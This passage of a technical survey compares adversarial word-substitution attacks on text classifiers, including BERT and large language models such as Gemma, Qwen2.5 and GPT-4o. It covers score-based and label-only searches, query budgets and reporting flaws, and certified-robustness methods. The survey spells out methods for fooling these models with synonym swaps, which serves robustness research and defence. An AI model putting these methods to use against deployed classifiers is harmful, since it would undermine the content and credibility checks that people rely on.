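Newer comparisons include large language models but tend to control fewer variables. BODEGA, a benchmark described in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), tests eight attacks against an LSTM, BERT, and Gemma models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger models were not reliably harder to fool. In fact-checking, the best targeted attack on the larger Gemma scored 27% higher than the best on BERT, on a measure that combines attack success with similarity to the original text.

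BODEGA runs each attack with its own default candidates, so it compares whole attacks rather than search methods. BAE and BERT-Attack both take candidates from BERT, but BAE changed 60% of the labels on news articles and BERT-Attack changed 90%, averaged over the four victim classifiers. Implementations of the same search also differ a lot. Particle swarm search used an average of 309 queries on those articles, while Yoo and colleagues' version used 62,346 on much shorter Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates.

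Przybyła and colleagues added a query limit and got broadly similar results on Gemma and BERT. Their own attack asks a language model to rephrase parts of the text, breaks the answers into small changes and combines these with beam search. One of its two versions had the best overall score in 15 of 16 pairings of task and victim. This is good evidence for the complete attack but doesn't show that its search is better, because the rephrasings also supply different candidates. Averaged over tasks and victims, an older beam search showed its advantage only once the limit reached 250 queries.

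Belde and colleagues kept the candidates fixed, using WordNet, and attacked six victim models. On IMDB, their sentence-level method with three segments used 25% fewer queries than deletion ranking against GPT-2, 11% fewer against T5 and 4% fewer against GPT-Neo, but slightly more against Llama 3. A saving measured on one language model may therefore disappear on another. Belde and colleagues set no query budget. Guo and colleagues and Liang and colleagues do set one when they attack language models, but their attacks use only labels, not scores. A score-based comparison with shared candidates, fixed budgets and current language models would be more useful than another new attack.

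### Two averages, two winners

Belde and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues, and Maheshwary and colleagues average the number of queries over successful attacks only, whereas Lee and colleagues and the BODEGA benchmark average over all attacked texts. This choice can change which attack looks more efficient.

Suppose two attacks each try the same ten texts with a budget of 100 queries per text. Five texts are easy, four are harder and one is impossible. A failed attack uses the whole budget.

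| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries on each easy text | 20 | 16 |
| Queries on each harder text | 100, fails | 70 |
| Queries on the impossible text | 100, fails | 100, fails |
| Texts fooled | 5 | 9 |
| Average over successful attacks | 20 | 40 |
| Average over all texts | 60 | 46 |
| Average over texts that both fool | 20 | 16 |

Attack B fools the classifier on more texts than attack A and never needs more queries on any text. But B looks half as efficient when queries are averaged only over successful attacks, because its successes include harder texts on which A fails.

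On GPT-2, one of Belde and colleagues' combined methods averaged 463 queries on IMDB, compared with 593 for deletion ranking, but it succeeded only 69% of the time, compared with 90%. Its average may be lower simply because it failed on the reviews that require many queries.

Averaging over all texts also has a flaw, since it rewards an attack for stopping early on texts it cannot fool. If attack A stopped after 30 queries on each of those texts, its average would drop from 60 to 25, well below B's, but it would still fool only five texts. *Explain2Attack* (2020) sensibly treats using fewer queries as an improvement only if the success rate does not fall, so it also reports query use relative to success.

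Lee and colleagues handle the problem better by also averaging query counts over the texts on which both attacks succeeded and by plotting success against queries. *Square Attack* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, is another good example. It reports the failure rate, the average and median number of queries, and the full curve. The median is useful because a few very long attacks can inflate the average.

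### What a query count leaves out

Two programs running nominally the same search can also report different query counts. In the pseudocode by Yoo and colleagues, greedy search scores every candidate in a round before checking whether the best text flips the label. For a 20-word text with ten candidates per word, the first round takes 200 queries. If exactly one of those texts flips the label, a program that checks each text as it scores it and stops at the flip needs about 100 queries on average. After the label flips, other attacks keep querying to undo changes, and a fair comparison has to count those queries separately.

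Repeated texts matter most for searches that keep a population. In the "I love this movie" example, 60 particles that each start with one substitution contain at most four different texts, so a program that stores the classifier's outputs needs at most four queries for them instead of 60. On SNLI with word vectors, particle swarm search averaged 1,248 queries, while greedy search averaged 7. Many of the 1,248 were probably repeats, because the search space is so small.

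Some attacks move work to other models. Przybyła and colleagues do not count calls to their rephrasing attack's language model as queries, and *SEP-Attack* prepares its texts on substitute classifiers. Leaving this work out of the query count is reasonable if the victim's owner limits or charges for queries, but not if the aim is to save computing time. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned to write adversarial texts succeeded 85.5% of the time with 48 queries on film reviews, while an established attack under the same constraints reached 67.7% with 52. Training the model with a reward for fooling the victim presumably took many more queries, which someone attacking only a few texts would have to count.

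*WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of web attacks, warns that the query count of an attack that uses gradients is not comparable with a black-box budget, because each gradient reveals much more than a score.

Extra computation outside the victim model can also cancel out the time saved by making fewer queries. The Bayesian attack has to refit its statistical model, and sentence filters run another neural network on the altered texts. Lee and colleagues therefore measured running time against XLNet-large, a large transformer, and found that their attack was still faster than PWWS. The result could be different for a small, fast classifier, because each avoided query would save very little time.

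A report on a new search should therefore contain at least the following:

- the source of the candidates, every filter with its limit, and the edit limit, all identical for the searches compared
- the success rate at several budgets, or preferably the whole curve, on the same texts
- the average and median number of queries, with a statement of which texts they cover and how failures count
- the rule for stopping, and whether repeated texts and queries after the first success count
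- any queries used for training or tuning, calls to other models, and total running time on named hardware
- the spread over repeated runs if the search makes random choices, as Liu and colleagues gave for the genetic algorithm over ten runs.

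## Attacks that see only the predicted label

The searches compared so far use the classifier's scores to decide which text to try next. Without scores, most attacks first flip the label with more changes than they need, then look for a smaller set, or one that keeps the text closer in meaning to the original.

### What disappears with the scores

In the "I love this movie" example, a score-based attacker who tries the four single replacements sees scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15 and can continue from the best, while a label-only attacker sees "positive" all four times.

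In the set formulation, the objective is now 1 if the label flips and 0 otherwise. "Favor" and "picture" each gain 0 alone and 1 together, so the submodularity ratio γ and the guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) are both 0. Greedy search can only choose at random among substitutions that each gain 0. Deletion ranking fails for the same reason. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label, so almost all the words look equally unimportant.

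Lacking scores matters less when one replacement is enough to change the predicted label. The attacker can then find it by testing replacements one at a time, but has no scores for choosing which to test first.

Once the label has flipped, each answer becomes informative. Starting from "I favor this picture", the attacker can restore "love", see the label return to "positive" and conclude that "favor" was necessary. The attacker can also measure how similar two texts are without querying the victim. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, therefore state the problem as

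maximise similarity(x, x′), subject to the classifier mislabelling x′,

where x is the original text and x′ the altered one. This resembles the fewest-changes problem, but the aim is similarity, not a low count.

### Flip, then shrink

Maheshwary and colleagues, who later designed the attack that combines attention and hashing, start with two cheap steps:

1. Pick 30% of the positions at random and give each a random synonym, one after another, until the label flips. The synonyms are the 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors with the right part of speech.
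2. Test each changed word by restoring the original. Sort the words that pass by how similar the restored text is to the original text, then restore them in that order until the next one would flip the label back.

For a 20-word text, the first step changes at most six words. If the first random draw succeeds, the two steps together take at most 18 queries.

The second step can leave useless changes behind. Suppose the label stays flipped as long as change A or change B is in place, and change C does nothing. Each of the three passes the test because undoing it alone keeps the label flipped. If the order is A, B, C, the attack undoes A, finds that it can't also undo B, and stops without trying C.

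A genetic search then improves what is left. It keeps up to 30 texts that all fool the classifier and combines pairs of them, favouring those most similar to the original. To mutate a text, it picks a changed position and tries the original word there, which gives it another chance to remove C. If this restores the original label, the search tries every synonym in that position and keeps the most similar text that still fools the classifier. One mutation can take 51 queries, so a generation can take about 1,500.

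The table shows what each step contributes against BERT.

| Steps used | IMDB: words changed, similarity | Yelp: words changed, similarity | SNLI: words changed, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Start and restoring words | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| Start and genetic search | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
| All three | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

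On IMDB, restoring original words removes 70% of the changes and takes about two queries per changed word. The genetic search removes about half of the remaining changes but takes far more queries.

The full attack lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, and changed half as many words. This doesn't show that scores are useless, because Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts, and TextFooler goes through the words only once and rejects texts below a minimum similarity.

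### Improving the substitutes with fewer queries

In *Text Hoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues improve a single text instead of a population. Their attack, TextHoaxer, represents each substitution as a shift from the original word's vector to the substitute's. In each round it adds a random change to all the shifts and converts the results into words by taking the nearest synonyms. It puts these synonyms into the original text, largest shift first, until the label flips. If the new text is more similar to the original than the current one is, the attack moves the shifts in the direction of the random change; otherwise it moves them the opposite way. Two penalties discourage large shifts and changes to many words.

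TextHoaxer uses the gradient of the similarity score and queries the victim model only to check that the label is still wrong. With 1,000 queries per text against BERT, it changed 11.9% of the words on MR, compared with 14.5% for the genetic search. On IMDB, the figures were 5.2% and 5.6%.

The genetic search also wastes queries by testing every synonym before it compares their similarity. Computing similarity takes no queries, so an attacker can sort the synonyms first and stop at the first one that works. *SSPAttack*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind local search), does this and also narrows the list. For each changed position, it samples five synonyms and looks for one that keeps the label flipped, called the anchor. It assumes that synonyms closer to the anchor than to the original word will probably fool the classifier too, so it tests only those, in order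 of similarity to the original.

SSPAttack also rebuilds the text from the original in every round, adding the improved substitutes one at a time until the label flips. It then discards any substitutes it has not added.

Against BERT, SSPAttack changed 2.5% of the words on IMDB, the genetic search 3.4% and TextHoaxer 4.9%. This time the genetic search changed fewer words than TextHoaxer, and its 3.4% is close to the 3.1% it reached with no query limit, so it may have had more queries than in the test by Ye and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also attacked the sentiment services of Google and Alibaba, with 750 queries for each of 100 short film reviews. On Google's service, SSPAttack changed 7.7% of the words with a similarity of 0.80, and TextHoaxer changed 8.1% with a similarity of 0.75. At Google's listed price, running either attack on all 100 reviews would cost about $70.

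*HQA-Attack* (2024), by largely the same team, also restores original words, chooses an order for the remaining positions and improves them one by one. According to Guo and colleagues, it uses an intermediate synonym to represent a promising direction at each position, which again avoids querying the whole list. If three attempts to improve a text fail, it resumes from one of the last few texts.

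### Finding the important words from labels alone

A random start can change the wrong words, and later steps then spend queries on repairing it. Zhu and colleagues begin with the original text instead and try to recover a word importance ranking from labels. Their attack, LimeAttack, applies LIME to labels instead of scores. It masks random groups of words, records the label of each masked text and fits the linear model

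label ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ × [word i is present],

giving more weight to texts that resemble the original. The coefficient θᵢ is the importance of word i.

The attack queries as many masked texts as there are words, so the model has one more coefficient than observations. A complexity penalty makes the fit possible, but the ranking is bound to be rough. If no masked text changes the predicted label, there is no ranking. The ranking still helps overall. With 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, LimeAttack succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 30.1% when it took the words in random order.

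LimeAttack then runs a beam search of width ten. It has no scores for choosing which texts to keep, so it takes roughly a third from those most similar to the original, a third from the least similar and a third at random. Keeping only the most similar texts lowered the success rate to 35.8%, and keeping only the least similar lowered it to 31.5%. Very similar texts are probably too far from flipping the label, while very different ones use up the edit limit on poor substitutes.

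Zhu and colleagues gave LimeAttack and four other label-only attacks the same 50 candidates per word, 100 queries and an edit limit of 10%. LimeAttack came first against BERT on MR with 29.2%, but the other four were all between 26.5% and 27.0%. The average MR text in this test has 18 words, and the successful attacks changed 5.9% of them, or about one word. At this edit limit, attacking a short text mostly means guessing which of several hundred single replacements works, and rarely involves combining changes without scores.

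### Words that hold the label in place

LimeAttack scores each word separately. PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, looks for a group of words that keeps the label stable when other words disappear. They define the retention precision of a set S as

p(S) = the probability that the label stays the same when the attack keeps S and randomly masks other words.

A pivot set is a small set of words whose retention precision is above 0.85. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" has the highest retention precision of any single word, but it is below 0.85. Adding "character" raises the precision above 0.85, so the two words form a pivot set.

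Estimating p(S) takes queries, and there are many sets to compare. Liang and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query is a play that pays out if the label stays the same. The attack works as follows:

1. Mask random words in a few copies of the text. If the label looks too stable, give up on the text and save the queries.
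2. Starting from the empty set, form candidate sets by adding each word in turn.
3. Use a bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB to spend queries on the leading set and its strongest rival until their confidence intervals separate. Keep the winner, and add another word if it is still below the threshold.
4. Replace the pivot words with near synonyms, choosing the altered text most similar to the original. If queries remain, continue with the other words in order of their estimates.

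The bandit algorithm has a guarantee, but the settings used in the experiments make it too weak to be useful. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set's retention precision is within ε of the best, and Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85. If the best set has a precision of 0.95, the chosen set is guaranteed a precision of only 0.05, with a probability of at least 15%. The confidence intervals are similarly unreliable. If five masked texts all keep their label, the lower bound on the precision is 0.85^(1/5), or 0.97. With the more usual δ of 0.05, it would be 0.55.

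The query budget is also tight. Finding the pivot set can take up to 80 of the 100 queries. If each candidate needs five samples of its own at the start, an 18-word sentence takes 90 queries for those samples alone.

The reasoning also has a gap, because words that are enough to keep a label are not always words whose replacement flips it. In the review with three uses of "terrible", keeping any one of them might be enough for "negative", but replacing that one leaves two others. In practice, the pivot words are still better targets than random ones. In attacks on an LSTM with a budget of 100 queries, choosing the set at random lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

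The next table compares PivotAttack with the best of seven other attacks, all with 100 queries. LeapAttack and HyGloadAttack, like TextHoaxer, search in word-vector space.

| Victim model and dataset | PivotAttack: success, words changed | Best other attack: success, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 47.5%, 5.9% | HyGloadAttack: 41.3%, 5.7% |
| BERT, Yelp | 9.7%, 1.0% | HyGloadAttack: 9.7%, 2.1% |
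| Gemma 3 zero-shot, MR | 62.2%, 4.8% | LeapAttack: 60.3%, 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 zero-shot, Yelp | 39.8%, 0.6% | LimeAttack: 38.6%, 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, MR | 32.1%, 6.4% | LimeAttack: 30.0%, 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yelp | 3.9%, 1.6% | LimeAttack: 3.7%, 2.0% |

Most of these leads are small, and a looser edit limit may account for some of them. PivotAttack's limit starts at 10% and rises with the number of queries left. When Liang and colleagues fixed it at 10% against the LSTM, the success rate fell to 47.2% on MR and 14.4% on Yelp, slightly below the best competing attacks' 48.3% and 14.5%. If those attacks also had a fixed 10% limit, as they did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, PivotAttack has no lead on either dataset under the same limit.

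The most striking result, 93.5% success against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on Yahoo questions, also needs a caveat. The model classified only 23.7% of the questions correctly into ten topics, so the attack was changing the answers of a model that could barely do the task.

Against BERT on Yelp, the altered texts' similarity to the originals was 0.995 for PivotAttack and 0.993 or 0.994 for the five attacks compared with it. When an attack changes only one to three words in a hundred, similarity doesn't distinguish good substitutes from bad ones.

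### Sampling whole combinations

Guo and colleagues return to the random start but object to improving positions one at a time, since settling one position can rule out good combinations with others. Their attack, LBA, takes a random walk through the combinations:

1. Flip the label with random synonyms and restore the words that turn out to be unnecessary.
2. Pick one of the changed positions at random and propose a random synonym for it.
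3. Calculate, without a query, how promising the new text is compared with the current one. Accept it with a probability that depends on the answer.
4. Query the victim only if the proposal is accepted. If the label is still wrong, record which positions were changed and try to restore more original words.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The rating in step 3 is the product of two parts. The first, prior knowledge about quality, is a weighted sum of similarity (25%), reduction in changed words (50%), grammar (15%) and fluency (10%). The second, posterior knowledge, depends on how often changes at the chosen position have appeared in texts that fooled the classifier. With the first part alone, 21.8% of the accepted texts flipped the label, compared with 28.8% with both parts.

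The acceptance rule comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. With π for the rating, it is

min(1, π(new) g(current | new) / [π(current) g(new | current)]).

The g terms normally correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. In LBA they depend on similarity and, as published, slightly favour the less similar text, which is the opposite of their stated purpose. The effect is too small to matter much, since a text that is 0.05 more similar has its ratio reduced by about 5%. The method's convergence guarantee is also of little use here, because the rating changes during the search and the walk lasts at most 1,000 queries.

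LBA only revisits positions that its random starting text changed, so it doesn't cover all combinations of positions either. If the starting text left an important word unchanged, LBA can't replace it later.

All the label-only attacks that Guo and colleagues compare use the same kind of random start, so they have the same success rate. They differ in how they use the remaining queries, as these results against BERT show.

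| Dataset and budget | LBA: words changed, similarity | TextHoaxer: words changed, similarity | HQA-Attack: words changed, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 14.0%, 0.848 | 21.6%, 0.794 | 25.2%, 0.761 |
| MR, 150 queries | 12.1%, 0.874 | 15.8%, 0.853 | 14.4%, 0.874 |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 4.2%, 0.973 | 14.1%, 0.903 | 17.9%, 0.864 |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 3.7%, 0.977 | 8.8%, 0.945 | 10.1%, 0.929 |

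LBA has a large advantage on long reviews and at the smallest budgets. By 150 queries on short reviews, HQA-Attack matches LBA on similarity.

Fooling the language models mostly took more word changes. With 50 queries on MR, the attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against LLaMA 2, where LBA changed 14.9% of the words with a similarity of 0.83. Against the small GPT-4o variant, they succeeded 71.7% of the time, and LBA changed 19.8% of the words with a similarity of 0.79. With 200 queries on Yelp, they succeeded 50.7% of the time against the GPT-4o variant, and LBA changed 22.3% of the words, which is more than 30 words in an average review and enough for a reader to notice.

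Attacks that changed fewer words did not always preserve the label better. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the MR reviews that the attacks had altered with 50 queries. GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's, although LBA had changed a third fewer words.

### Several attacks under one budget

Different attacks fail on different texts, so an attacker can try a second one when the first fails. OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, runs three attacks in a fixed order. It starts with HQA-Attack, then runs VIWHard, which trains a separate model to find important words, and then TextHacker, a local search guided by a record of past flips. Each attack starts from the original text and uses the queries left over from the earlier ones. OASIS stops at the first text that flips the label within the limits given earlier, including the shared budget of 1,000 queries.

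Chen and colleagues chose this chain with a genetic algorithm that compared success rates and edits on 100 MR texts, with BERT as the victim. Seven attacks form only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three, though they call an exhaustive search impractical. Their genetic search, with thirty chains over ten generations, can take up to 330 evaluations, counting repeats. They could probably have used less computation than either search by running each attack once on every text, recording when it succeeded or gave up, and working out the result of most chains from those records.

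The selected chain then attacked other models and datasets without further tuning.

| Victim model | SST-2: OASIS → best single attack | Yahoo: OASIS → best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3% → 36.5% (HQA-Attack, LeapAttack) | 79.8% → 76.1% (HQA-Attack) |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% → 43.8% (HQA-Attack) | 61.2% → 55.6% (HQA-Attack) |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot | 48.7% → 47.2% (LimeAttack) | 51.5% → 49.4% (LimeAttack) |
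| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned | 42.0% → 37.5% (HQA-Attack) | 56.5% → 55.8% (HQA-Attack) |

The chain changed between 6.3% and 6.9% of the words on SST-2 and between 2.2% and 4.4% on Yahoo. Its main benefit may be reliability, because an attacker who doesn't know the victim model can't tell which single attack to choose. HQA-Attack is the best single attack on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, but against the same model used zero-shot on SST-2, it succeeds only 18.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for LimeAttack.

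The smaller gains are harder to trust because one control experiment gave an inconsistent result. HQA-Attack followed by TextHoaxer and SSPAttack succeeded on 49.5% of the Yahoo texts against the fine-tuned model, compared with 55.8% for HQA-Attack alone. The chain should succeed at least as often as HQA-Attack alone, because HQA-Attack runs first and has access to the whole budget. Either the two runs used different settings or the results vary by more than the 0.7 points that separate OASIS from HQA-Attack.

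The order of the attacks matters. A chain with VIWHard first and HQA-Attack second reached only 27.3% on the same texts, presumably because VIWHard had used most of the queries. Restarting HQA-Attack from a new random text whenever it stops early would be a useful control. Without it, the gain from combining different methods can't be separated from the gain from spending leftover queries.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

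The budget is usually the same for every attack within a paper, but the rules differ so much between papers that the success rates are for different tasks. These are the results for each paper's own attack against BERT on MR, all with 100 queries.

| Study | Edit limit | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 29.2% | 5.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | 10%, rising with unused queries | 47.5% | 5.9% |
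| Guo and colleagues | none | 93.6% | 12.4% |

Even for the same attack, results differ between papers. LimeAttack's success rate on this dataset is 29.2% in its own paper and 40.1% in the PivotAttack paper, with the same budget and a BERT model of almost the same accuracy. TextHoaxer, with 1,000 queries per IMDB review, changed 5.2% of the words in one paper and 8.8% in another. Guo and colleagues count the queries used to find the first successful text, which may explain part of that gap.

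Not all comparisons use the same candidate substitutes for every attack. Ye et al. and Zhu et al. give every label-only attack the same synonyms. VIWHard, which appears in the PivotAttack and OASIS comparisons, takes its substitutes from a masked language model, so it searches a different set of candidates.

Several of these attacks maximise a sentence encoder's similarity score and are then judged on quality by the same score. Ye and colleagues also asked people to rank altered texts from six attacks by similarity to the original. TextHoaxer and the genetic search tied with an average rank of 3.39, and the worst attack had 3.67, so readers saw almost none of the improvement that the encoder measured.

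### What the scores were worth

Ye and colleagues included TextFooler and three other score-based attacks in their comparison but gave them only labels. Their results show that these attacks perform badly without scores, but not how much scores help. Guo and colleagues provide a better test of that, because they gave TextFooler the scores and ran it on the same victim models with the same budgets as the label-only attacks. These are the results against BERT.

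| Dataset and budget | TextFooler, with scores: success, words changed, similarity | LBA, labels only: success, words changed, similarity |
|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 13.7%, 11.4%, 0.885 | 90.7%, 14.0%, 0.848 |
| MR, 150 queries | 73.2%, 14.9%, 0.851 | 94.6%, 12.1%, 0.874 |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 40.3%, 3.1%, 0.983 | 87.3%, 4.2%, 0.973 |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 75.0%, 5.4%, 0.968 | 93.3%, 3.7%, 0.977 |

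The attack without scores succeeds more often in every row. At the larger budgets it also changes fewer words, even though its averages include harder texts on which TextFooler failed. TextBugger, another score-based attack, does no better, with 63.3% on MR and 76.1% on IMDB at the largest budgets.

Success rates differ partly because a label-only attack counts as successful here however many words it changes, while TextFooler has to pass its similarity filter. Ranking words also takes about 20 of TextFooler's 50 queries on a short review and more than 200 of its 400 on a long one, so random synonyms can flip the label before TextFooler tests its first substitute.

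The difference in edits is more interesting, because TextFooler never removes a change, whereas LBA uses most of its query budget to remove them. At these budgets, this shrinking step seems to help more than TextFooler's use of scores. TextFooler is a fairly weak comparison, though, because the Bayesian attack has both scores and a shrinking step. Measuring the benefit of scores would require comparing an attack of that kind with LBA under the same candidates, filters and edit limit.

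## Proving that no substitution changes the label

When an attack fails on a text, the classifier may withstand every allowed substitution, or the search may have missed a combination that works. Only a proof can rule out the second explanation. Some researchers therefore calculate a number that the objective cannot exceed anywhere in the search space, without querying the texts one by one. An attack and a proof then bracket the best possible score from both sides:

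best score found by an attack ≤ best score in the search space ≤ proven upper bound.

In the "I love this movie" example, greedy search finds a text that scores 0.40, while the best text scores 0.60. Suppose a proof method gives an upper bound of 0.75. These results place the best score between 0.40 and 0.75, so they don't establish whether any text passes 0.50 and flips the label. A better search would show that one does by finding the text that scores 0.60. If the upper bound were below 0.50, no search could find a text that flips the label.

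A failed attack proves nothing about the versions of a text it did not query, which are nearly all of them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) puts the median number of possible versions of an IMDB review at 10³¹, even with at most eight candidates per word. In a small search space, the attacker can find the true maximum by testing every version. Liu and colleagues did this for an SST-2 sentence and found that local search had come close to the maximum.

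### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues adapted interval bound propagation (IBP), a method from image classification. For each position, they enclose the vectors of the original word and all its candidates in a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. They then calculate a range for each unit of the network, layer by layer, up to the final score.

In a linear layer, the upper end of a unit's range combines the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. The lower end does the reverse. The next step is often to apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both ends of the range.

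Suppose the attacker can replace only the word "love", and each word has a vector of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The network has two units, A and B, and the margin is 2 × ReLU(A) + ReLU(B) − 5. The classifier outputs the wrong label when the margin is above zero.

| | love | like | favor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| A = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 3 |
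| B = x₁ − x₂ | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| ReLU(A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| ReLU(B) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Margin | −3 | −3 | −1 | −5 to 3 |

No word flips the label, since the highest margin among the candidates is −1. But the interval's upper bound is 3, so the method cannot prove this. Part of the error comes from the box, which contains the point (2, 2), where the margin is 1 but there is no candidate. The rest comes from treating the units separately. A is highest at (2, 2) and B at (2, 0), and the calculation adds the two maximums although no single point reaches both.

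These errors can only make the upper bound too high, so IBP may fail to certify a robust text but never certifies a vulnerable one. The guarantee holds with certainty for every combination of candidates at all positions at once. Checking it takes little computation, because a single pass through the network tracks both ends of every range.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no interval bound propagation (IBP) result for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with the network's depth and become too loose to use.

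Jia and colleagues tightened the bounds by training the network to minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. The boxes start at almost zero size and grow to full size during training. A trainable layer also transforms each word's vector before the program draws the box, so that the box fits the candidates more tightly.

This training lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.7% to 81.7% for a convolutional network and from 89.1% to 77.6% for a BiLSTM.

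### Bounds on slope and curvature

Bouri and Saoud limit how steeply the output can change. Each entry Mᵢⱼ of their Growth Bound Matrix is a number that the slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j never exceeds in size. If a substitution shifts coordinate j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

In the example above, the slope of the margin is at most 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Replacing "love" with "favor" shifts each coordinate by 2, so the margin can rise by at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, from −3 to 7. IBP gave a bound of 3, and the real value is −1. The new bound is looser here because it applies the steepest slope to the whole shift and ignores that the coordinates move in opposite directions.

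The matrix is more useful as a training penalty. Bouri and Saoud add the sum of its entries to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in the word vectors. When they trained a BiLSTM this way, one pass over the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes with IBP.

Bouri and Saoud report "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but this figure is the share of reviews that a BiLSTM still classified correctly under particle swarm search. Another attack, PWWS, lowered the same model's accuracy to 76.8%. The inequality is a real guarantee, but they never use it to certify individual test texts. For the BiLSTM, they also compute the matrix only for the last step in each reading direction, so the matrix alone does not bound the effect of a word in the middle of a review.

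*S-GBT* extends the method to curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change. It bounds the second derivatives with numbers Tᵢⱼₖ and adds a term to the limit on the change:

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

This bound can never be tighter than the old one, contrary to the abstract's claim of tighter certified robustness, because the first sum is already a valid limit and the added term is never negative. A tighter bound would use the slope at the original text instead of the worst slope anywhere. That would require a smooth network, but the convolutional network uses max pooling, which is not smooth.

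Penalising curvature could still produce a more robust classifier, but the results that seem to show a large gain may not be directly comparable. *S-GBT* measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the figures for the Growth Bound Matrix come from the earlier paper and appear to count all texts. Multiplying the S-GBT results by the model's accuracy on unaltered texts puts both on the same scale.

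| Model, dataset and attack | Growth Bound Matrix | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Yahoo, particle swarm | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo, particle swarm | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |
| Convolutional, IMDB, PWWS | 76.3% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB, PWWS | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |

After this conversion, S-GBT does worse than the older method in all twelve of the paper's comparisons. The 90.7% that the paper calls certified also comes from an attack.

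### Voting over random versions

Interval and slope bounds need the network's parameters, which the owners of many large language models keep private. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs. It creates many random versions of a text, labels each one with the model and returns the label with the most votes. Its guarantee applies to this voting classifier, not to the model on its own.

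A simple version hides random words and leaves s of the n words visible. If an attacker has changed d words, some of the random versions show none of them. The original and altered texts look identical in those versions and get the same label. The correct label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n.

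For a 20-word text with four visible words, Δ is 20% for one changed word, 37% for two and 51% for three. If there are two labels and the correct one has 90% of the vote, it keeps at least 53% after two changes but could lose after three. The certified radius, the number of changes the guarantee covers, is therefore two.

Nobody can test every random version, so the vote share is estimated from a sample and the guarantee is statistical. In CluCERT, Wang and colleagues use 1,000 versions per text, which takes about as many model calls as TextFooler needs to attack a long film review. They use a 95% confidence level, so up to one certificate in twenty may be wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 votes go to one label, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 88%, which still gives a radius of two in this example.

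Smoothing by hiding words gives a guarantee that covers changes at only a few positions, but allows any replacement word at each. This can make the guarantee too broad. If it covers one change to "a good film", it also covers "a bad film", for which the old label is wrong.

CluCERT adds three steps to reduce the noise. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then fills the hidden positions with synonyms and keeps only the largest cluster of versions with similar meanings. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the underlying model, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for hiding words alone. The radius applies to the shortened text, so it does not cover changes that affect which words the language model keeps.

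The added steps also weaken the proof, which requires the original and altered texts to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. A WordNet synonym depends on the word it replaces, so if the attacker has changed "love" to "like", the method may fill that position with a synonym of "like", which makes the two texts differ.

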